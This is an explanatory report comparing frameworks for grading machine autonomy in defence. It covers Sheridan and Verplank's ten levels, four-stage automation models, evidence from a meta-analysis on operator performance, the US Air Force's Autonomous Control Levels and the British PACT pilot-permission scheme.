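# Levels of machine autonomy in defence: cognitive, physical and operational frameworks compared

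## What autonomy levels are and what they were meant to settle

A level of autonomy is a grade on a scale of how much a machine does without a person. Researchers have graded machines this way since the 1970s, at first under the name "level of automation", and armed forces now have scales of their own. Grading is hard because a machine can do one job almost unaided and leave another entirely to people. An ordinary surveillance drone, for example, takes off, follows a route that someone entered before the flight, and lands with nobody at the controls, but analysts on the ground study its pictures to work out whether a truck is a fuel tanker or a missile launcher. Anyone who gives the drone a single grade must first choose which of the two jobs to grade.

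A car that drives itself from one address to another raises the same problem, since the passenger still picks the address. In *Autonomous Systems*, a book that a NATO headquarters published in 2015, Williams and Scharre conclude from such cases that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. They prefer the term "system with autonomous functions" to "autonomous system". DSIAC's *Systems Engineering of Autonomy* (2020), an article from a US defence information centre, starts from much the same question, whether engineers design autonomous systems or systems with autonomy.

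### The basic terms

Automation means giving a machine a task that a person used to do. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note that looks ahead to 2035, describes an automated system as one that responds to its sensors by following a fixed set of rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. Autonomy, in the sense of delegated decision-making, also lets the machine choose among several courses of action within limits that people have set. Under the ministry's definition, an observer can predict an autonomous system's overall activity, but perhaps not each action. For example, a drone that turns left at a stored waypoint is automated, while one that picks its own way around a storm has some autonomy. An engineer could fairly object that the second drone is also following rules, though a longer set of them.

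Function allocation means deciding which parts of a task the person does and which the machine does. In the case of the surveillance drone, the machine does the flying and the analysts do the interpretation. Human-machine teaming means arranging people and machines to do a task together, each depending on the other's work. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from a British and an American think tank, also requires a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both. For example, an operator's orders limit what a drone does over the battlefield, and the drone's classification of a target may change what the operator does next. Artillery does not qualify, because a gun produces no information of its own for the crew to take into account.

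Soldiers and engineers also describe control by the person's position relative to a "loop", the decision cycle that military writers divide into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). With a person in the loop, the machine waits for approval before each action. With a person on the loop, it carries on while someone watches and can stop it. With a person out of the loop, nobody takes any further part once the machine has started. These phrases describe only the relation of control. As Williams and Scharre point out, a toaster and a landmine both leave the person out of the loop, though both work by a simple mechanical switch. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that a machine's autonomy can also vary at each stage of the OODA loop, and that a fuller ranking would take account of this.

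### Three axes for comparison

Published frameworks grade different things, and three axes make it easier to see which.

The cognitive axis is how much of the sensing, interpreting, planning and deciding the machine does. In May 2021 soldiers of a British armoured infantry brigade tested a machine-learning engine that processed data on terrain and surroundings for their planners. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), it cut planning time significantly and gave results at least as good as the human team's. The ministry gives no figures, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The example still shows the cognitive axis separately from the physical one, because the engine did a good deal of mental work without moving anything.

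The physical axis covers what the machine does by moving and acting in the world, and how difficult its surroundings are. A remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot rates high on this axis because it works in places too dangerous for people, but low on the cognitive axis because its operator does the thinking.

The operational axis covers the mission, authority and place in the chain of command that people give the machine. Many armed forces have defences that can fire on incoming missiles and rockets faster than a person could respond. Williams and Scharre report that militaries had used them only for the immediate defence of bases and vehicles with people in them, under controllers who could break off an engagement. If a commander sent the same weapon forward to hunt for targets by itself, its operational grade would change a great deal, even though its sensors and software would be no more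 capable.

These axes are a grid for comparison, and no published defence framework appears to use the three names together. Kaushal and colleagues come closest. They reserve "human-machine collaboration" for cognitive tasks, above all decision-making, and "human-machine teaming" for complex tasks in physical spaces, but they have no third axis for authority. Williams and Scharre have three dimensions, but none measures how difficult the physical setting is. Theirs are the command-and-control relationship between person and machine, the sophistication of the machine's decision-making, and the type of function it performs. The British Army's *Generating Human-Machine Teams* (2022) uses "operational" more narrowly, for systems that directly affect the battlefield in real time, and puts decision-support tools in a separate class called "mission support". This report places planning tools on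 the operational axis because they too have a mission and an authority.

### Five disputes

A scale of autonomy levels lists possible ways to divide work between person and machine, but it gives designers no reason to choose one. Kaushal and colleagues argue from comparative advantage that people do better where context matters and where a problem calls for creative exploration, while machines do better where the job needs speed, precision, repetition or very large volumes of data. They therefore advise armed forces to delegate to machines as much as possible and to move people to the edge of what machines can do. Six years earlier, the UK Ministry of Defence had warned against a similar approach, writing that automating whatever you can and leaving people the remainder is likely to produce systems that are cheap "but neither resilient nor effective". The two positions do not fully conflict,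 because Kaushal and colleagues want people to have the work they are good at, not the leftovers. Still, "as much as possible" is a risky instruction. The ministry also noted that as one operator takes on more machines, any drop in the reliability of the automation quickly erodes trust and adds to the operator's mental workload. The right division thus depends on how many machines each operator handles and how reliable the automation is, which a level does not record. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) quotes a US advisory task force's 2012 complaint that levels drew attention to the machine and away from the human-machine system.

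Buyers want to compare systems. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) cites one researcher who considers levels vital for this purpose, and a 2013 work that calls discrete levels meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. Both views have some merit. In 2015 a hobbyist could buy a drone for under $1,000 that took off, landed, flew a stored route and followed a moving object by itself. Williams and Scharre credit such drones with more autonomy than the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military aircraft that crews fly by remote control. That is a fair comparison of how the aircraft fly, but it is useless for deciding which one an air force should buy. Yet buyers without a common vocabulary are worse off. In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, Yamada and Schaefer (2025) complain that vendors apply the word "autonomous" to anything from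 an advanced autopilot to a fully independent system, and that the government cannot choose well among suppliers until it has shared definitions. Both are executives at companies that sell autonomy to the Pentagon, an interest they declare. This is more of a reason to scrutinise the technical standard they recommend than the complaint itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a similar gap inside the US Air Force, where warfighters do not know what kinds of autonomy are possible, engineers often do not understand what warfighters need, and no framework connects the two.

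Testing raises a harder problem. If a machine follows fixed rules, a tester can check the rules. In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, Ilachinski (2017) compared the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons with its testing practice. The directive required analysis of unanticipated behaviour, in realistic conditions and against adversaries who adapt, but he found that existing practice made no allowance for any of this. Nobody can test all the possible states of a complex system, and the number grows further once the tester includes everything that might happen around it. A machine that learns in service also changes after it passes the test, so Ilachinski wanted repeated certification, at intervals that depend on each system's history. Testers could use an autonomy level to estimate roughly how much testing to plan. But existing scales model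 a system at design time, as *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* observes, and much of what worried Ilachinski appears only later.

Commanders have to know how much they may delegate to a machine. Williams and Scharre list what an armed drone might be programmed to do if it loses its radio link: return to base, carry on with reconnaissance, strike fixed targets that someone approved beforehand, hunt for mobile ones, or shoot back if fired upon. The same aircraft could do any of these, so choosing among them means deciding how much authority to give it. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* leaves that decision to the commander, who weighs the risk along with dozens of other factors and keeps all responsibility for the mission. If that is right, the manufacturer cannot settle the matter when it builds the machine. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts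 this when it makes the proper degree of human oversight depend on mission objectives and operational context as well as on design. An autonomy scale can still give a commander words for an order, such as "supervised only", but it does not settle how much to delegate.

Finally, legislators and officials need to know which machines a rule covers. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a Nevada law allowing driverless cars on public roads defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substitutes artificial intelligence for human decision-making. Ordinary new cars already did this in small ways, through anti-lock brakes and crash-avoidance systems, so the law ended up restricting their sale and Nevada swiftly repealed it.

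Critics thought the ministry's own definition erred in the other direction, because it required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no existing machine could do. *Shifting definitions* (2018), a briefing from the British campaign group Article 36, pointed out that this let Britain promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons, and sound progressive, without accepting any limit on the weapons it was likely to build. When the ministry repeated the promise, it conceded that Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships at close range, was "very highly automated". A House of Lords committee asked the government to bring its definition into line with other countries', and the government refused.

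### No agreed definition, and the appeal of a number

An annex to the UK Ministry of Defence's concept note acknowledges that there is "no clear, definable and universally agreed boundary" between automation and autonomy, and distinguishes three uses of the word "autonomy". In technical talk, a system is autonomous if it can do its task without continuous human control, so a landmine may qualify. In ethical and legal debate, the word implies agency, so no machine qualifies. The annex prefers a third, relative use, in which autonomy is a capability to accomplish a particular task and comes in degrees.

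Definitions were no more settled in American sources. Ilachinski found neither a universally accepted definition nor an agreed taxonomy, and considered the lack of a common language a major obstacle to developing autonomous weapons. He defines autonomy as different in kind from automation, because an autonomous system must cope with situations that nobody foresaw or programmed it to handle. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a research survey, instead treats autonomy as a higher level of automation. Definitions have become little clearer over time. The UK Government's *Concept information note 4* (2024) describes the terminology as evolving as fast as the technology, and the European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation among EU states, still treats a common taxonomy as something governments and industry have yet to develop.

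A numbered scale is attractive because it lets people put off deciding whether a system is autonomous, a decision that may determine whether a treaty or a ministerial promise applies. Two officials who disagree about where autonomy begins can still agree that one drone does more without a person than another, and they can write a contract or a test plan on that basis.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets out five grades along a gradient from manual control through automation to autonomy, so nobody has to define exactly where automation stops. At grade 1 a person operates the system, and at grade 2 the system assists the operator. At grade 3, "task autonomy", the system carries out pre-set tasks independently once the operator has started them. At grade 4 the operator selects an action and the system performs it under supervision, in specified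 conditions. At grade 5 the system makes its own decisions within goals that people have defined.

The surveillance drone still does not fit a single grade, because its flying fits grade 3 and the interpretation of its pictures fits grade 1. The grades form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but not equal distances, so they cannot soundly be averaged. Averaging them would give grade 2, "operator assistance", which describes neither the flying nor the analysts' work. The European Defence Agency proposes to grade "autonomy as a function", with a separate level for each thing a system does. The drone would then have two accurate grades instead of a single misleading one, but the scale would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

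## The ten-level scale and the four stages of a task

The best-known autonomy scale dates from 1978, has ten levels and grades one decision at a time. In 2000, one of its inventors helped to divide a task into four stages, each with its own level. The European Defence Agency now proposes a similar approach, grading each function. Psychologists and engineers still disagree about whether a higher level changes human performance predictably, and therefore about whether designers should use levels at all.

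### Remote control under the sea

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles, particularly the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine with its own sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. They worked at the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the US Navy funded the research through the Office of Naval Research. The Navy had a practical use for the research because one of its laboratories, the Naval Ocean Systems Center, was developing a mechanical arm for a free-swimming submersible and listed Sheridan's research as part of the same effort.

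Human divers were close to the greatest depth they could reach, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A crewed submersible could go deeper, but its pressure hull and life support made it expensive. A teleoperator needed neither, but its arm was clumsier than a human hand, its cameras could not see through murky water, and delay and noise on the link made it hard to steer. Nobody could yet build a robot to do an unfamiliar undersea job alone. The MIT group therefore favoured supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from afar and steps in to steer or reprogram it.

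The laboratory's experimental arm, SUPERMAN, worked this way. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered commands to grip, make a half turn and pull. If the arm met more than a set force as it pulled, the nut was still on the thread, and the program repeated the turn. Once the resistance fell below that force, the program treated the nut as off, stopped, and gave control back to the operator. The operator could also take over at any moment by pulling the control stick.

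### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank's scale applies to a single decision. The table paraphrases the version that became standard, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Works out the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and acts |
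| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses among them and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, then acts |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out after a limited time | Can veto it before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only when asked | Can ask |
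| 9 | Acts, and determines for itself whether to report | Learns only what the machine passes on |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The steps between levels differ in kind, not just in how much they hand over to the machine. From level 1 to level 4 the person makes the choice and only the machine's advice changes, though the person may never consider an option that the machine drops at level 3. At level 5 the person still chooses, but the machine carries out the choice once the person approves it. Authority first shifts at level 6, where the machine goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action, even if the operator was simply distracted. At level 7 the operator loses that veto.

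At levels 7, 8 and 9, the machine makes the same decision and takes the same action, and the levels differ only in what the person is told. Reports affect later decisions, not the one the scale grades, but they still matter because a commander who learns that a weapon has fired at a friendly aircraft can switch it off before it fires again. Level 10 removes even these reports, and in the 1978 wording the machine also decides whether to do the job at all.

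In military terms, a person is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 upwards. This match is useful but crude, because a two-second veto and a ten-minute veto both count as level 6, though only the longer one gives an officer time to check a target. Approval at level 5 can be just as superficial. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes a US delegation to an international group of experts on autonomous weapons as arguing that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

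An outsider would also struggle to tell a machine's level by watching it, since a weapon at level 7 and one at level 9 behave identically towards their targets. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* proposes a way round this for a five-level scale. An observer would record the machine's actions as a string of symbols, look up a matching string of human actions in a table, and calculate the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one string into the other. A larger distance would mean a higher level. The proposal is theoretical. If a machine drove exactly as a person does, the distance would be zero, and the observer could conclude only that the machine was at level 1 or above.

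Much of the criticism of the ten levels concerns uses that their inventors did not intend. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or it isn't. The scale was never meant to guide design, though critics complained that it didn't. Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, objects more fundamentally that a single line from human control to computer autonomy makes more of one look like less of the other, whereas designers should seek high levels of both. A drone that holds its position in a gusty wind, yet lands as soon as its operator tells it to, has both. Someone who used the scale strictly could answer that there is no conflict, because the wind corrections are at level 10 and the decision to land is at level 1. But people often give the whole drone one number, and Shneiderman's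 objection is sound against that practice.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate, and how far. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can be automated to a low or high degree, largely independently of the others. For example, a machine can make the diagnosis and a doctor choose the treatment, or the reverse. The ten levels describe the deciding stage best, since most of them concern options and approval. The stages resemble the OODA loop, which a later scale for military aircraft uses directly.

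The SGR-1 is a sentry gun made by Samsung. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, it targets autonomously, using motion detectors, but does not navigate, move or pull the trigger by itself. Its automation is high at the gathering stage, because the detectors monitor the ground without human help, and at the analysing stage, because the gun picks out moving objects as possible targets. Motion alone does not distinguish a soldier from a farmer, but the grade measures how much of the analysis the machine does, not how well it does it. Automation is low at the deciding stage, because a person decides whether to shoot, and at the acting stage, because the gun does not fire until that person makes it.

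Many precision-guided munitions have nearly the opposite profile. People find the target and choose to attack it. The munition then flies there and detonates by itself, and some also navigate on their own.

| Stage | Sentry gun | Precision-guided munition |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High | Low |
| Analysing it | High | Low |
| Deciding | Low | Low |
| Acting | Low | High |

Suppose an official wants one number for each weapon, and counts "low" as 0 and "high" as 10. The gun averages 5 and the munition 2.5, so the gun looks twice as autonomous, although only the munition, once launched, can kill without further human action. The two weapons tie at 10 if the official uses the highest stage instead of the average, and at 0 if he uses only the deciding stage. Which stages matter depends on the question. A lawyer who asks whether a person chose the target needs the analysing and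 deciding stages, while a safety officer who asks whether anyone can stop the weapon after launch needs the acting stage. Averaging is also unsound because these grades, too, are only ordinal.

### What happens to people as the level rises

The four stages would be useful to designers if the effects of automation differed between stages. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested this with their own ten-level scale. Each level assigned monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels and sometimes had to take over because the automation failed.

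Performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen option, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Letting the computer select the option lowered workload and raised situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), but improved performance only slightly. Surprisingly, performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, so a middle level of automation, with the work shared, is not necessarily a safe compromise.

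A 2014 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, provides broader evidence than one experiment with thirty people. It combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked a system as more automated than another if it had a higher level at the same stage, a later stage at the same level, or both a higher level and a later stage. This rule could not rank a pair like the sentry gun and the munition, where one has a higher level early in the task and the other has a higher level late in the task. None of the 18 experiments had compared such a pair.

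For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. In its simplest form, tau is the number of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of +1 means that the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that it fell with every increase, and 0 means no consistent relation. The method ignores the size of a difference, so an improvement of one per cent counts as much as a doubling if both are statistically significant.

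| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people performed better while it worked and worse when it stopped working. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The evidence is strong for the benefit and weaker for the costs. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four. Endsley and Kaber's experiment was one of the two in which it rose (tau = +0.80), yet workload in that experiment was lower when the computer selected the option. A ranking by overall degree of automation does not show this, because it does not distinguish which function the computer had taken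 over.

The most striking result comes from six of the 18 experiments, which tested the boundary between analysing and deciding. They compared automation that only informed people with automation that also chose, or helped to choose, an action. In these six experiments the average tau for performance while the automation worked rose to +0.68, and for performance after a breakdown it fell to −0.90. The researchers suggest that people lose track of the situation when they do not have to choose for themselves. On this view, designers worried about breakdowns should keep the operator involved in deciding and acting. The advice is plausible, but −0.90 is weaker evidence than it seems because, judging by the results for each experiment, only two of the six tested how people coped by hand after a breakdown.

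*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result in a military setting. Pilots worked by hand, with partial automation and with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target but the pilot controlled weapon release, so the machine handed over to the pilot between the analysis and decision stages. Pilots tracked least accurately by hand. They responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the study therefore concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. The result shows that pilots stayed more alert when they had something to decide, but not that they chose targets well, which is more important for a weapon.

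### Where the trade-off did not appear

Several of the pooled experiments showed no lumberjack effect, including two on drones. In one, US Air Force personnel who were new to the task planned routes for drones. Their situation awareness did not change as automation increased, but their routine performance got worse (tau = −0.82), which happened in none of the other 15 experiments. In the other, operators scheduled the work of several drones at once, and the degree of automation made no consistent difference to performance or awareness. An air traffic control experiment showed no relation between the degree of automation and any of the meta-analysis's six measures.

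These exceptions may be due to chance, since small experiments often miss real effects. But they matter for defence because they come from work that is closer to military work than most of the other experiments. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three experiments used experts in realistic simulations. The researchers found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but three experiments were unlikely to reveal a difference. No experiment trained people beforehand to deal with a failure, as an air force would normally train a crew. The trade-off could be smaller among people who had practised taking over, but we cannot tell from the pooled data.

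Machine help can also do harm at the first stage, where the levels seem least dangerous. An abstract in MetaTOC's listing for the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave combat teams images from an unmanned vehicle. Teams with the images were slower to respond to threats and to get their bearings than teams without them. They also reported a higher workload, more frustration and more difficulty attending to their surroundings. The experimenters attributed part of this to the novelty of the equipment and how they had introduced it, and called for new team roles and more training. The experiment tested an extra source of information, not a higher level of automation, but it suggests that a machine which only gathers information does not necessarily reduce workload, because somebody has to look at the images.

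Some designers try to avoid the trade-off with adaptive automation, which moves work between person and machine as the situation or the operator's condition changes. In experiments that tested it at each stage of a task, people adapted better when the machine took over gathering information or carrying out actions than when it took over the thinking in between. An adaptive system has no fixed level to record, so a buyer would need to know its full range of levels and what triggers a change.

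More recent research on cars is no more consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled studies of cars that do part of the driving while a person stays responsible, and they describe the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. The studies also disagreed on whether drivers looked away from the road much more often. All these cars would get roughly the same grade, so the grade alone cannot explain why their drivers behaved differently.

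### The 2018 dispute over keeping levels

These inconsistencies led to an argument in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018. David Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment with Endsley, opened it with a critique of the whole family of models that came close to criticising his own work. He argued that models of types and levels rest on an account of how people process information, which may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The outcome probably depends on more than how people process information. He wanted researchers to leave constrained, artificial tasks and study the problems that designers of real systems face.

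Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with most of this and went further, suggesting that the field might do better to give up levels. They pointed to a frustrating gap between what the models predict and what people observe in real operations. Their criticism has some force against the 2014 meta-analysis, whose data come mainly from students doing simplified tasks. In a naval operations room, several people with years of training follow procedures and talk to each other. If one of them loses track of the situation, a colleague may notice, which a model of one person's mind doesn't account for.

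Christopher Miller, another contributor, objected that even a good scale loses information when it divides a varied relationship between person and machine into discrete levels. At level 6, for example, the time allowed for a veto may matter more to the operator than the level number.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach he had helped to create. He described where the stages and levels came from, and argued that both simplifying and elaborating the trade-off model could answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. A simpler model, for instance one that distinguishes only between machines that analyse and machines that decide, is easy for a designer to use but leaves out teams, training and the time allowed for a veto. A more elaborate model could include all of these, but it would need far more data than 18 experiments provide.

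The disagreement is partly about whether the four-stage model is being used to describe systems or to predict how people will perform with them. It describes systems well because it distinguishes the sentry gun from the munition, which a single number cannot do, and needs no theory of how people will behave. Its predictions are much less certain. A designer who reads that a certain level will cut workload or preserve awareness has good reason to ask who took part in the experiments. A US advisory task force had already told the Pentagon in 2012 to stop using levels, for separate reasons. To learn whether the predictions hold in military work, researchers would have to give trained crews the same realistic mission with different stages automated, and then make the automation fail.

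## Scales for military aircraft: what the machine can do and what the pilot permits

A fighter pilot who flies alongside a drone needs to know what the drone can do without help and decide how much of that to allow. Capability and permission are easy to confuse. If a drone never fires without permission, an observer cannot tell whether it lacks the software to choose a target or its commander has forbidden it to choose one. The US Air Force Research Laboratory graded what an aircraft can do, while a British team working at about the same time graded what a pilot permits. Two decades later the Mitchell Institute, a Virginia think tank that studies air power, designed a scale for pilots and engineers to share, whose levels include some capability and some permission.

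### Autonomous Control Levels

Bruce Clough, an engineer at the Air Force laboratory, published the best-known version of its Autonomous Control Levels in 2002. Like the UK Ministry of Defence, he distinguished automatic systems from autonomous ones. His scale has eleven steps, paraphrased here.

| Level | Name | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | Obeys a remote pilot, who sees through its camera |
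| 1 | Execute preplanned mission | Follows a stored route, with stored plans for aborting |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Switches to another stored or newly sent plan if conditions change |
| 3 | Robust response to faults and events | Compensates for most control failures, and goes home if it can no longer do the mission |
| 4 | Fault- and event-adaptive vehicle | Replans its own route in flight |
| 5 | Multi-vehicle coordination | Carries out its part of a plan that people have given to a group |
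| 6 | Multi-vehicle cooperation | Receives a goal with the rest of its group, and plans routes jointly |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Predicts enemy movements over a short period, and plans its own tasks within the group |
| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Infers enemy tactics and picks targets of opportunity, with little supervision of the group |
| 9 | Battlespace swarm cognizance | Infers enemy strategy and pursues a strategic goal with its group, unsupervised |
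| 10 | Fully autonomous | Does the whole job with little guidance |

Clough's full chart describes each level in four columns, one for each stage of the OODA loop. At level 4, for example, the aircraft observes partly through data from friendly forces. It orients itself by diagnosing its own faults, within a tactical plan and rules of engagement that people have assigned. It decides by replanning its route in response to events, and it acts by carrying out the plan while keeping hundreds of yards from other aircraft. Distance is one of the chart's few measurable criteria. A level 1 aircraft needs miles of empty air around it, while a level 5 aircraft may come within 100 yards of another, as it must to refuel in flight.

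An assessor can compare an aircraft with the chart one column at a time, but the levels may differ between columns. Suppose a drone can replan its own route, as at level 4, but can only detect a fault, not judge how serious it is, as at level 2. Strictly, the drone is at level 2, because an aircraft must do everything in a row to qualify for that level. That rating leaves out the replanning, which the four-stage model would record separately.

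An aircraft's autonomy level can also change during a flight. According to *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a remotely piloted aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper may respond to a lost data link by flying a triangular pattern until its fuel is nearly at the minimum, then returning to base. Under remote control, the Reaper is close to level 0. When the link fails, its capabilities stay the same, but it behaves like a level 1 aircraft because it follows a stored plan.

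The laboratory built the scale to plan research, and for this purpose the exact grade of one aircraft matters less. The Pentagon's roadmaps for uncrewed aircraft in the early 2000s used an earlier version, which ran from remotely guided flight at level 1 to fully autonomous swarms at level 10. The roadmaps plotted aircraft by level and year, with the Predator and the Global Hawk, both already flying, near the bottom and planned combat drones higher up. A research manager could see which capabilities were missing. To get from level 3 to level 4, for instance, engineers had to put route planning on board.

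This was more specific than most official writing of the time. Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013), in *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, reviewed more than 100 US government documents for the research organisation MITRE. They found that before 2011 the armed services mostly used "autonomy" as a general label for progress in uncrewed vehicles rather than for a particular ability to perceive, reason or plan. Working groups also spent several years debating how to define levels of autonomy, until a Pentagon advisory board recommended in 2012 that they stop.

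### Cooperation as a measure of autonomy

Every level from 5 to 9 on Clough's scale depends on several aircraft working together. A level 4 aircraft uses data from its allies but carries out its plan alone, and a level 10 aircraft coordinates with others only as necessary. Machines that work alone therefore get odd grades. Grabowski and Rajkowski describe a planned uncrewed US vessel that would stay at sea for months and follow submarines through shipping lanes. An aircraft with a similar job would find it hard to pass level 4, however well it interpreted what it found, because it would have no group to coordinate with. But a flock of cheap drones that used a few simple rules to keep their distance from one another could meet some of the criteria for level 5.

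These steps therefore measure the difficulty of the mission as well as autonomy. There is still a good case for Clough's ordering, because four pilots who attack together have to agree who takes which target, and if four drones settle this among themselves, machines have taken over mental work that people used to do. The Air Force also had a practical reason to value cooperation. According to Grabowski and Rajkowski, a single Predator needed four operators constantly on watch, and in its 2009 plan the service envisaged one operator monitoring a group of partly autonomous aircraft. A drone that cannot cooperate is less useful for that aim, even if it is very capable alone.

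Using the same number to compare a solitary drone with a member of a swarm causes problems. NIST, the US standards institute, lists Clough as a contributor to ALFUS, a later framework that gives separate scores for the mission, the environment and independence from people.

### PACT: permission as a contract

The British scheme came from research on crewed jets. Pilots of fast jets can black out in tight turns or suffer spatial disorientation, losing their sense of which way is up. Disorientation accounted for about a fifth of the US Air Force's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000, and for 60 deaths. Researchers had proposed a "safety net" that would take control until the pilot recovered, but pilots worried about its reliability, and it was hard to win support for overriding them. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson for a NATO symposium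 in April 2002, proposes getting round this objection by having the pilot agree in advance, task by task, what the computer may do.

The Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT) scheme came out of the Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year project funded by the UK Ministry of Defence. Each agreement is called a "contract", a word aircrew already used in cooperative air defence, and sets one task at one of six levels of autonomy.

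| Level | Name | What the computer may do | What the pilot keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Full authority |
| 1 | At call | Advise, if asked | Full authority |
| 2 | Advisory | Advise without being asked | Acceptance of the advice, and the action |
| 3 | In support | Advise, then act if authorised | Authorisation |
| 4 | Direct support | Advise, then act unless told not to | A veto |
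| 5 | Automatic | Act by itself | The power to interrupt |

The four middle names are British Army terms for the ways one unit can support another, so military users would already know roughly what they meant. PACT has fewer levels than Sheridan and Verplank's scale partly because it does not separate levels by what the machine reports afterwards. Its level 3 resembles their level 5, where the machine waits for approval, and its level 4 resembles their level 6, where the machine allows time for a veto before acting. PACT has no equivalent of their top level, at which the machine disregards the person, because the pilot can interrupt even at PACT's level 5.

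The pilot can set a task's level of autonomy through standing preferences or while planning the flight, and can change it in the air by voice, touchscreen or buttons on the throttle and stick. The computer can also change the level by itself, but only under rules the pilot has accepted.

Chaff is a cloud of reflective material that an aircraft releases to confuse enemy radar. In the British demonstration, for instance, the contract for chaff set the default at level 5, so the computer released it without asking. Once less than 30 per cent of the supply remained, the level could drop, but only to 4, 2 or 0. In Taylor and colleagues' worked example, it drops to 4, so the computer announces that it is about to release chaff and the pilot can cancel.

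### When the pilot is in trouble

The team also wrote a storyboard about a pilot flying home from an attack on an airfield. A missile explodes close to the jet and fuel begins to leak. While the pilot studies two alternative routes on a map, the jet loses height and he does not react. Cockpit sensors track his gaze, heart and brain activity, and the computer combines these signals with flight-path data. The results indicate stress and possible disorientation, so the contracts begin to change.

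Flight control rises from level 1 to level 2, and the computer now advises the pilot to check his altitude without waiting to be asked. Ground-collision avoidance rises from 2 to 3. Jamming and flares rise from 3 to 4 because the new route crosses an area that enemy missiles cover, but the manoeuvre for dodging missiles drops from 3 to 2 because the jet is short of fuel. The computer is as capable as it was a minute earlier, so a PACT level measures what the pilot permits the computer to do and gives little information about its skill.

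Permission can also mean less than it appears to. For a pilot who knows he is disoriented but cannot recover, Taylor and colleagues propose level 4 for flight control, not level 5. He formally keeps his authority because he can revoke the computer's action. But a pilot who has blacked out cannot revoke anything, so for him the two levels are the same in practice. The paper allows for "implicit" consent in such a case, based on a contract the pilot accepted before take-off, perhaps without imagining these circumstances. The value of that consent depends on the quality of the rules he accepted and of the sensors that trigger them.

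### What the British trials found

The team demonstrated the defensive and rerouting functions at Farnborough on 23 March 2001. Phil O'Dell, a Royal Air Force test pilot, flew the events of the storyboard successfully and repeatedly. This showed that the system could run, but not that it helped the pilot. The team had made the mission too hard for a pilot without such aid, but Taylor and colleagues report no results for an unaided pilot, no error rates and no workload scores. They added the disorientation episode to the storyboard for the 2002 paper, so the demonstration apparently did not test it.

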